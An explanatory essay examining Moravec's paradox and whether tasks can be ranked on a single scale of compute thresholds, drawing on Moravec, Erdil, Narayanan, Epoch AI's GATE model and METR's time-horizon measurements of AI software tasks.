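# Moravec's paradox and whether tasks can be ranked by the compute they need

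## What a single ordering of tasks would mean

Moravec's paradox is the observation that engineers can fairly easily make a computer play checkers or pass an intelligence test, yet struggle to give it the sight and movement of a one-year-old child. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, put it forward in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The paradox concerns the order in which machines become able to do tasks. Many forecasts of AI automation rest on a more general claim about that order. They assume that every task needs a certain amount of computation, so the tasks people do can be ranked from least to most, and that AI becomes able to do them in that order as computing power grows.

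A single ordering is attractive because someone who knows how far along it AI has come, where the remaining tasks stand and how fast computing power grows could calculate when AI will be able to do each of them. But it depends on the strong assumption that a system able to do one task should be able to do every task that needs less computation. If drafting a contract needs more computation than folding a shirt, then a system that can draft contracts should also be able to fold shirts.

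### Tasks, models and compute

A *task* is a piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as adding up a column of figures. How finely to divide work into tasks is a choice. Korinek and Suh (2024) divide it very finely in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, an economic study of AI that can do everything humans can (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). A standard database of occupations lists teaching economics as one task, but Korinek and Suh split it into many, including recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions, grading problem sets and reading students' faces. They intend their ordering to apply to these small pieces, which they call atomistic tasks.

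A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions or assignments with a rule for scoring them. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. Leading models had scored above 80% on it by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts. The report also finds that benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean the system can do the related work.

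Models use computation in both training and inference. In *training*, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers using examples. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, for instance to plan a trip. The unit for both is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. *Training compute* is the number of FLOP used to make the model, and *inference compute* is the number used to run it on a task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, puts the training compute of xAI's model Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its list *models over 1e25 flop* gives 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

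Numbers this large are easier to compare in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten. Grok 4 took about fifteen times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a little over one OOM. This figure is rough because Epoch inferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute from remarks about cost, and its estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The true gap could be between 0.7 and 1.7 OOMs.

Raw FLOP counts leave out software progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less computation. To put more computation and better algorithms on one scale, forecasters use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) explains that if each year's new ideas halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, effective compute doubles every year, even if nobody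 buys more chips. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that seven years after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, developers could match its accuracy with 44 times less training compute. With AlexNet as the reference, one FLOP under the later methods was equivalent to 44 under the old ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that effective compute is a relative measure. Someone must first choose a yardstick, such as a model's error in predicting unseen text, and the factor holds for that yardstick.

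A *compute threshold*, finally, is the effective compute at which AI becomes able to do a given task. If summarising a news story had a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, models below that figure would fail at it and models above would succeed. (Writers on regulation use the same phrase for an amount of training compute at which legal duties begin, which is a different matter.)

### Three claims in one rule

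Korinek and Suh express the assumption by giving every task a complexity *i* and the state of technology an index *I*. Machines can do the tasks with *i* below *I*, and only people can do the rest. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's account of its own economic model, numbers tasks from 0 (simplest) to 1 (most complex), so when AI can do a share *x* of them, it can do exactly the tasks from 0 to *x*. If *E* is a model's effective compute and *θ* is a task's threshold, the rule is that the model can do the task if and only if *E* ≥ *θ*.

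The rule combines three claims:

1. Each task has a threshold.
2. All the thresholds lie on one scale.
3. A system past a higher threshold can do everything below it.

These claims can fail separately, with different consequences. The claim that each task has a threshold fails if no amount of compute would be enough for some task. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes a framework that sets aside some probability for this possibility in the case of AGI. Among narrower tasks, picking hit songs and predicting stock prices look like candidates, since the necessary information may be missing. The claim would also fail if models gained an ability with more compute and lost it again with more still. A few such tasks would matter little, because a forecaster could set them aside and the rest might still fit a single ordering perfectly.

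Each task might well require a definite amount of compute at any given moment, but for a single ordering to last, better algorithms must reduce all the requirements in roughly the same proportion, or at least never so unequally that two tasks change places. Suppose that training a model to read X-rays takes 10²⁴ FLOP and training one to prove theorems takes 10²⁵. If a new method halves the first figure and cuts the second a hundredfold, X-rays take 5 × 10²³ FLOP and theorems 10²³. The order has reversed, and no single software factor describes the change. *GATE* lists as a limitation that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension. Even within one field, the factor can depend on the level of performance chosen as the reference. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that Hernandez and Brown probably found slower progress than they would have with a higher bar, because they used AlexNet's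 rather low accuracy.

Nesting is the claim that a single system past a higher threshold can also do every task with a lower one. It can fail even if every task has a threshold and all the thresholds are on the same scale. Suppose 10²² FLOP is enough to train a decent translator and 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a strong chess player. A developer who uses 10²³ FLOP to train a system only on chess gets one that is past both thresholds but cannot translate.

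Forecasters can avoid this problem because they usually want to know what AI as a whole can do. Davidson explicitly allows AGI to be many systems working together. But if a task counts as mastered once any system can do it, the mastered tasks can always be ordered by when a system first did them, regardless of how much compute they need. That order cannot turn out wrong, and it cannot be used to predict anything unless there is some reason to think that the remaining tasks also have places in it and that someone could find those places beforehand.

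### Four orders that are easy to confuse

People who call a task easy or hard may be ranking it by how difficult it is for humans, how much compute it needs, when AI takes it over, or how often current models get it right.

Tasks that are hard for humans can need little compute, as arithmetic shows. Korinek and Suh note that an arithmetic operation takes one FLOP on a basic computer, while a human brain, which did not evolve for arithmetic, probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, plots difficulty for people and difficulty for AI on separate axes. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both, while playing soccer is easy only for people. Whether the two orderings are similar, opposite or mostly unrelated is an empirical question that definitions can't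 settle.

Ranking tasks by compute is ambiguous because the compute can be for training or for inference. Korinek and Suh define a task's compute intensity as the FLOP a machine executes in performing it, which is inference compute, while the thresholds in *GATE* are mainly about training compute. One can partly replace the other, as when a chess program of fixed quality plays better because it searches more moves. *GATE* uses a rate of one to two OOMs of inference for one OOM of training. At two for one, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given a hundred times the usual inference compute does as well as a model trained with 10³¹ FLOP. This substitution stops working beyond a few OOMs. A task that rewards long search may therefore rank low in training compute if the model can take its time, and high if it must answer at once.

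The date a task is automated depends on much besides compute, so a task that needs little compute can still be automated very late. Davidson's milestones concern the share of tasks that AI *could readily* automate. He distinguishes this from the share it actually does automate, which lags because of habit, regulation and caution. Narayanan points out that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than fifteen years ago, and people have only recently begun to reckon with the consequences. Korinek and Suh add that a society may decide to keep priests and judges human even when machines could do the work.

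Evaluators measure success rates, which are rarely 0 or 100%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models went from under 5% success on hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to over 40%. Whether that counts as crossing a threshold depends on the success rate required, and this choice can change the order in which models become able to do tasks, as well as the dates. Suppose a small model succeeds at translation 55% of the time and at bookkeeping 30%, while a larger one reaches 80% and 99%. A 50% threshold puts translation first, because the small model already meets it there, but a 95% threshold puts bookkeeping first, because the larger model meets it only on that task.

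### Why one crossing is enough

Take three imaginary models, Small, Medium and Large, with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, and four tasks.

| Model | Add up a column of figures | Summarise a news story | Solve a graduate chemistry problem | Run a month-long software project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | yes | no | no | no |
| Medium | yes | yes | no | no |
| Large | yes | yes | yes | no |

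The successes nest: each model does everything the smaller one does, and one task more. Someone who knew only that Large managed three tasks out of four could say which three. (Nesting alone does not show that compute is responsible. If Small and Large exchanged their FLOP figures, the successes would nest just as well, and ability would fall as compute rose.)

Now let Large fail at the news story.

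| Model | Add up a column of figures | Summarise a news story | Solve a graduate chemistry problem | Run a month-long software project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | yes | no | no | no |
| Medium | yes | yes | no | no |
| Large | yes | **no** | yes | no |

Medium can summarise the story but cannot solve the chemistry problem, while Large can solve the chemistry problem but cannot summarise the story. This pattern is a *crossing*, and rearranging the columns does not remove it. If the story is the easier task, Large should be able to summarise it, since it can solve the chemistry problem. If the chemistry problem is easier, Medium should be able to solve it. If they are equally hard, each model should do both or neither. Better estimates of the models' compute would not help, because the argument does not depend on them. The strict claim covers every pair of models and every pair of tasks,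 so one genuine exception refutes it.

The crossing does have to be genuine. If a model succeeds at each of three tasks nine times in ten, and its failures are independent, it will fail at least one of them in about 27% of runs through all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems produce inconsistent outputs even for identical inputs. A clumsy prompt or a poor *harness*, the software around the model during a test, can also make a model fail a task it could otherwise do. A crossing is reliable when both halves hold up over many attempts under the same conditions, and statisticians have formal tests for telling such a pattern from noise.

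Despite the crossing, the original ranking still gives the right answer in eleven of the twelve cells. The tasks now form a *partial order*, a ranking in which some pairs cannot be ranked against each other. Adding figures comes before both the news story and the chemistry problem, but those two have no order between them, perhaps because each is harder in a different respect. The software project stays at the top only because no model has done it yet. An approximate order like this may work well for guessing how many tasks the next model will manage, but it is a poor guide to whether that model can summarise the news.

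### What hangs on the answer

A forecaster wants to know whether progress on figures, news and chemistry helps predict when the software project, the column with no successes, will first be completed.

Suppose the strict ordering holds and the project's threshold is 10²⁸ FLOP, two OOMs above Large. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. If we take the halving time to be a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and reaches the project's threshold in two years. The threshold would have to be estimated, but under a strict ordering, the spacing of the thresholds AI has already passed is at least relevant evidence, and so is each new task it masters along the way.

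Without the ordering, that inference is unsupported. The software project may depend on something that the other three tasks don't require, so a model could improve at all three for years without getting closer to completing the project. Davidson points out that machines may by now have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people performed in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, yet the methods that did so came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate a fifth of today's cognitive tasks through its particular strengths, such as memorising a great deal or learning where data is plentiful, without getting much closer to automating the others. He observes that much of the evidence for a short last stretch, including the comparison of human and chimpanzee brains, depends on treating intelligence as one-dimensional, which leaves out this possibility.

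Narayanan thinks people need such predictions less than they suppose, because new technologies spread slowly enough for societies to react to abilities that already exist. Electric power, for example, took forty years to replace steam in factories. This seems largely right for jobs in the wider economy, but it is less convincing for AI research itself. Davidson expects far shorter delays there between AI gaining an ability and developers using it, which would leave less time to correct a wrong guess about which tasks AI will be able to do next.

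## Moravec's claim and the reasons given for it

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec compared how hard it was for engineers at the time to give computers a few skills. He called it "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, but he did not claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker came closer to that claim in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

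Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, made a related point in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he wrote that people are least aware of what their minds do best. This would explain why researchers underestimated vision. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early AI equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess, and did not count tasks that a four-year-old does effortlessly, such as telling a cup from a chair.

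Moravec had been making his own observation for at least ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he listed seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning among the hardest tasks to automate, so he counted at least one kind of reasoning as hard from the beginning. He knew the difficulty from his work with robots. He recalls in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that computers more powerful than those that had handled chess and calculus could find and grab a block on a table only sometimes, with luck. The Stanford Cart, a camera-guided robot of the 1970s, computed for about 15 minutes before each metre it moved and took about five hours to cross a large room.

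### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec blamed a shortage of computing power. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture with a million points. He guessed from the thickness of the visual cortex that the brain performs about a thousand simple operations on each picture, such as finding edges. At about ten pictures a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second, each covering a whole picture. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one operation, which made it about 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec lowered this figure to 100,000 because a computer doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

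His better-known estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and robot-vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

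10⁶ points × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre, a machine needs 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, to match everything a person does.

The step from retina to brain is the weakest. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec's own history of his forecasts, *Mind Children* scaled the retina up by number of neurons to get 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so the older method would yield 10¹² with those counts. The estimate can therefore change by two orders of magnitude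 depending on whether one scales by neuron count or by volume. It is also uncertain whether the parts of the brain that plan and speak work anything like a retina.

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so its chess was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the agreement is weak support for the brain estimate.

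### A ranking that differs from the one people feel

Moravec's 1998 figures amount to a ranking of tasks by inference compute.

| Task | Computing speed in MIPS |
|---|---|
| Calculate as well as an unaided person | under 0.000001 |
| Track a white line | 1 |
| Follow a road | 100 |
| Sense the rough layout of a space in three dimensions | 1,000 |
| Find objects in clutter | 10,000 |
| Play chess at world-champion level | 3,000,000 |
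| Match human behaviour overall | 100,000,000 |

Moravec's paradox is that ranking these tasks by the compute they need gives a quite different order from ranking them by how hard people find them. People find long sums tiring and very few people can play championship chess, but almost anyone can find a cup in a crowded cupboard without effort.

However, the figures don't support Pinker's slogan. Beating Kasparov takes 30,000 times as much computing speed as following a road, so a task that people find very hard can also need more computing speed from a machine. The comparison depends heavily on how well the machine must perform each task. By Moravec's conversion, a 100-MIPS robot that follows roads has about the power of a housefly's nervous system, and its vision is clearly below human level.

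The ranking also assumes that the machine has to work in real time. Programs that picked objects out of a bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and Moravec's figure of 10,000 MIPS would cut that to about four seconds. Tasks can rank much lower when speed doesn't matter. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years. It executed about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, which a computer matching Moravec's estimate of human brainpower would finish in a second and a half.

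### Rising water

Moravec illustrated the ranking as a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Growing computer power is water slowly flooding the landscape. It began to cover the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills by 1998, and he expected it to submerge the peaks within another half century.

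In Moravec's picture, the water is at the same level everywhere, so its height alone determines which tasks machines can do. This is the single ordering of tasks that Korinek and Suh express with their index of technology, and models of automation have adopted it. Moravec drew the picture this way because he saw computers as universal machines whose potential extends evenly over all tasks, while human ability is high only where survival long depended on it. But universality means only that a computer can run any program, and someone still has to find the right one.

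John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, had already made this point in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He also proposed a test based on Moravec's figures, which implied that a PDP-10 could carry out all thousand operations on one picture in 160,000 seconds, just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed were missing, Moravec should have been able to show a program that saw as well as a person, but very slowly.

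This is a strong objection to the claim that power was sufficient. Moravec also made a more modest claim, that fast machines help people find the programs. Researchers with slow computers spend their effort looking for shortcuts that may not exist, while those with fast ones can try crude methods, compare them and improve the best. There is some historical evidence for this. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but, Moravec reports, the machines available to AI researchers stayed near 1 MIPS, and results were poor. Chess was an exception, because it attracted sponsors with large computers, and chess programs kept improving. After 1990 the power available for AI doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive long distances. More software was also being learned from examples, so faster hardware doesn't explain all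 of this progress.

The hardware that Moravec asked for now exists. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He assumes that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, that each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and that each firing is roughly one arithmetic step. A single H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, is about as fast. Yet people were still much better than machines at many tasks, so Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks, which is closer to McCarthy's position than to Moravec's image of rising water.

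### What evolution could have passed on

Moravec's explanation for the order was evolutionary. In *Mind Children* he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old. In his view, it seems difficult because people are bad at it. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) he compared calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A person has to concentrate to calm the whole pool before the ripples show, whereas an abacus is like a shallow pan, where ripples form easily.

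To match a person at a task, a machine needs the brain's total power multiplied by the efficiency with which the brain applies that power to the task. For seeing, Moravec assumed that evolution had made the tissue very efficient, so a machine needs nearly all the power of the tissue involved. For chess, the efficiency was about a thirtieth. In arithmetic, a brain with the power of 10¹⁴ instructions per second delivers less than one, so a very weak machine can beat it.

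Erdil thinks the explanation captures something important but needs correcting, because the billion years of experience would have to reach each new brain through the genome, which is too small. A hundred trillion synapses at one byte each hold 100 terabytes, while Erdil puts the genome at about 400 megabytes. Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to 750 megabytes, but the brain holds more than 100,000 times as much as either figure. Moravec had noticed the mismatch by 1998 and inferred that the human brain consists largely of regular structures that learning then trims into shape.

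Evolution therefore can't have stored the brain's equivalent of a trained model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In Erdil's account, it could instead pass on the brain's architecture, its learning rule and some basic instincts, and each person then learns the rest. A brain running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP by the age of 30, or over about a billion seconds. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least fifty times as much.

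On this view, the skills hardest for machines are those for which evolution had both enough time and strong enough selection pressure to improve the learning machinery. Perception and movement meet both conditions, because they are very old and an animal that is bad at them dies. Abstract reasoning is too recent. Basic communication is old, but an animal that communicates well gains little while others of its species communicate badly, so there was little selection for it until human culture began to develop rapidly. Erdil concedes that the argument assumes there was room for improvement. If evolution had quickly reached the best possible design for vision, the remaining hundreds of millions of years would have added nothing.

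He also suggests why the order surprises people. Strong selection leaves little variation, so nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, whereas one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge difficulty by how far the best performers stand above the rest, so they think chess is hard and picking up a fork is easy. Erdil therefore expects AI to take over a task earlier when the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training time, is wider. In an Epoch AI podcast from about spring 2025, Erdil and Barnett give the example of chess. Programs needed about five orders of magnitude of added compute and better software to get from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion, although the two humans have brains of similar size.

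Erdil calls the rule one signal among many, and it has exceptions. Nearly every adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so there is no gap in skill, yet a trivial program plays it just as well. Vision doesn't fit the evolutionary order neatly either. It is far older than language, but Erdil says programs matched people at outlining objects in photographs in the 2010s, before chatbots became fluent.

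Erdil would probably answer that data, the second factor in his account, explains this. AI should master a task earlier if developers can train it on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. This is sensible, but the order then depends on both evolution and training data. Erdil's version of the paradox therefore gives only a partial order, because a recently evolved skill with little training data and an old skill with plenty can't be ranked unless someone knows how much data makes up for how much evolution.

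It also doesn't assign compute thresholds to individual tasks. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil takes the brain as proof that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10²⁴ FLOP of training and a human lifetime's data are enough for any cognitive task, given the right learning algorithm. Developers can already supply the compute and, for most tasks, the data. Finding the algorithm might take only as much compute as researchers have used so far, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP. It might also take up to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a physical limit on the useful computation evolution could have done. These estimates differ by at least fifteen orders of magnitude, which is too much to tell whether AI will master plumbing before surgery.

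### Erdil's predictions and their record

At the end of 2024 Erdil named four kinds of work that AI should partly or fully automate before others:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- large parts of senior management, where he expected AI to make managers more productive while people kept the jobs

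He expected automation to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later because their work needed complex physical skills. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he thought they did not need such skills, so working in person would not protect their jobs.

Mathematics and programming progressed as Erdil expected. In his conversation with Barnett, he says that in five years models went from below the weakest human competitive programmers to among the best in the world. He also admits that in late 2023 he had expected models to take perhaps twice as long to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AISI's measurements of hour-long software tasks show similar progress outside contests. These successes deserve only modest credit as predictions, because ten weeks after publishing the list, Erdil was already describing programming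 and mathematics as prominent abilities of current AI.

Management is harder to score because he did not say how much more productive managers would become. Early evidence suggested that AI models planned poorly. In the podcast he describes Anthropic's model Claude taking about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, even though it had been trained on many walkthroughs and could have told a stuck player what to do. Barnett found that an AI agent doing routine tasks on his computer kept getting stuck in loops. AISI's results on hour-long tasks suggest that this weakness has since shrunk, at least in software.

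The example also shows that the forecasting rule can give different predictions depending on which part of a job one considers. Chief executives differ enormously in skill, which suggests early automation. But their work also relies on sticking to a plan and noticing when it has stopped working. Nearly everyone can do this to some extent, which suggests late automation.

The clearest evidence on manual work comes from driving, and it is mixed. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, self-driving cars were already much safer than human drivers by January 2026. Driving relies heavily on perception, so Erdil's argument implies that it would be automated late. Self-driving cars did need long testing on public roads. Driving also requires far fewer kinds of movement than plumbing, so this success is weak evidence about plumbing.

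### Whether reasoning is a separate skill

Narayanan doubts that a machine can acquire abstract reasoning without the older abilities, as both versions of the evolutionary story assume. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that reasoning may be recent but builds on what animal brains have learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, and that perhaps nobody can learn it without that foundation. Moravec had praised STRIPS, a planning program written for an early mobile robot called Shakey, whose world contained only clean walls and a few large, smooth blocks. Narayanan points out that programs of this kind work in narrow settings with fully specified rules and fail outside them, because reasoning in open-ended situations needs common sense, which the paradox classes as hard for machines.

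Moravec agreed with much of this. He had listed common sense among the hardest tasks in 1978, and in a 1998 exchange he told the economist Robin Hanson that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. He said most intuitive intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second. If so, only reasoning in closed worlds such as chess belongs in the foothills, and a lawyer's or scientist's reasoning belongs near the peaks.

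The strongest form of Narayanan's objection is hard to maintain because language models became very good at mathematics and programming without first learning to walk or handle objects. Evidently, either much reasoning doesn't need the physical skills that animals have, or text can substitute for them well enough. His weaker suggestion, that there may be no single general skill called reasoning, fits the evidence better. A model can win programming contests and still get lost in a video-game cave, so it has only some of the abilities people call reasoning.

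Narayanan also offers an explanation based on feedback instead of evolution. AI gets good at chess because it can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but nothing can mark millions of legal arguments as quickly or as accurately. This account and Erdil's both predict early success in mathematics and programming, because evolution did little to prepare people for them and computers can check many of the answers. The two accounts disagree about novels and management, which Erdil puts on his early list even though good feedback on them is slow and disputed. They also disagree about picking up a cup, which is an ancient skill, but one where a sensor can immediately detect whether the cup has fallen. If robots learn to handle everyday objects before AI can write a first-rate novel or run a company, the availability of feedback will have predicted the order better than evolutionary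 age.

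## Does difficulty for humans predict difficulty for machines?

The evolutionary explanations of Moravec's paradox assume that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan objects that nobody has tested this. He would test it by rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and how hard it is for AI, then plotting the two ratings against each other. If the popular version of the paradox is right, the points should slope downwards.

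### The tasks nobody mentions

Narayanan plots tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI, and argues that AI researchers discuss only two of the four quadrants. One contains tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, such as playing soccer. These attract researchers because people show that the skill is possible and machines still lack it. The other contains tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI, such as searching the web, which companies invest in heavily because it makes people more productive.

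The other two quadrants get little attention. Programmers routinely automate tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is. Tasks that are hard for both include deciphering some ancient scripts and solving NP-complete problems, for which computer scientists have strong mathematical reasons to think no fast exact method exists. Researchers mostly avoid these tasks or work on easier, approximate versions.

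To see how much this selection matters, suppose there are 1,000 tasks, 250 in each quadrant, and researchers discuss every task in the two interesting quadrants but only a tenth of those in the other two.

| Quadrant | All tasks | Tasks researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 250 | 25 |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | 250 | 250 |
| Hard for people, easy for AI | 250 | 250 |
| Hard for both | 250 | 25 |
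| **Correlation** | **0** | **−0.82** |

Because half the tasks in each column are easy for people and half are easy for AI, the correlation is the number of tasks on which the two difficulties match, minus the number on which they differ, divided by the total. Across all tasks, it is (500 − 500) / 1,000 = 0. Across the tasks under discussion, it is (50 − 500) / 550, or about −0.82, so anyone who knew only about those tasks would think the paradox almost always holds.

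The same selection could make a positive correlation look negative. If 350 tasks were easy for both humans and machines, 350 were hard for both, and 150 fell in each of the other two quadrants, the correlation would be 0.4 across all the tasks but about −0.62 among those researchers discuss.

The familiar examples are therefore poor evidence for the popular version. However, Narayanan's argument doesn't show that the true correlation is zero, and it is hard to say what a fair sample of tasks would be. Anyone could add thousands of easy tasks by counting the measurement of each image's brightness as a separate task. Sampling from paid work looks more sensible, but employers have stopped paying people for much of what machines do well, so this sample would contain too few tasks that are easy for machines.

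A weaker version of the paradox is that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. This could be true of tasks in general even if the two difficulties are closely correlated within each kind of task. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is harder than multiplying three-digit numbers for both a person and a computer, and recognising a face is harder in fog than in sunlight for both. But a computer may do all the multiplications easily and struggle with all the faces.

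### Timing people on software tasks

The best-known measurements of how difficult the same tasks are for humans and for AI models come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. Their 170 tasks, in software engineering, machine learning and related work, take people from one second to 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts, and had each AI model try each task about eight times.

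They then fitted a curve for each model. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the model's chance of success is

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The fit determines two numbers, *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's *50% time horizon*. The slope *β* measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for these tasks, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes.

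The models succeeded much less often on tasks that took people longer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if tasks that were hard for people were easy for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. The models also tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Time horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

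This is strong evidence that the two orders broadly agree within software. But the longest task takes people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and over such a wide range even a crude measure of difficulty will seem to predict well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model is about as likely to fail a 25-minute task as a 3-minute one. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

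Tasks that take people the same time can also differ greatly in how hard they are for models. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. If length alone determined the chance of success, a model's repeated attempts at a task should all have had the same result about 60% of the time, but they did 83% of the time. The time people need for a task is thus much better at predicting how many software tasks a model can do than at predicting which ones.

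There is less evidence about the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes the enlarged set of 228 tasks, has human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR relied on estimates for the others.

### Which people, and which measure?

A task can be much harder for some people than for others. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on a few real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times but were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. Predictions depend heavily on whose times are used, because with a slope of 0.6, an eighteenfold difference in time changes a predicted success rate from 50% to 92%.

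Length also doesn't capture how messy a task is. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from figures published by OpenAI and Google that the research tasks AI can complete inside those companies are far shorter than METR's horizons suggest. This would make sense if real research is messier than METR's self-contained tasks.

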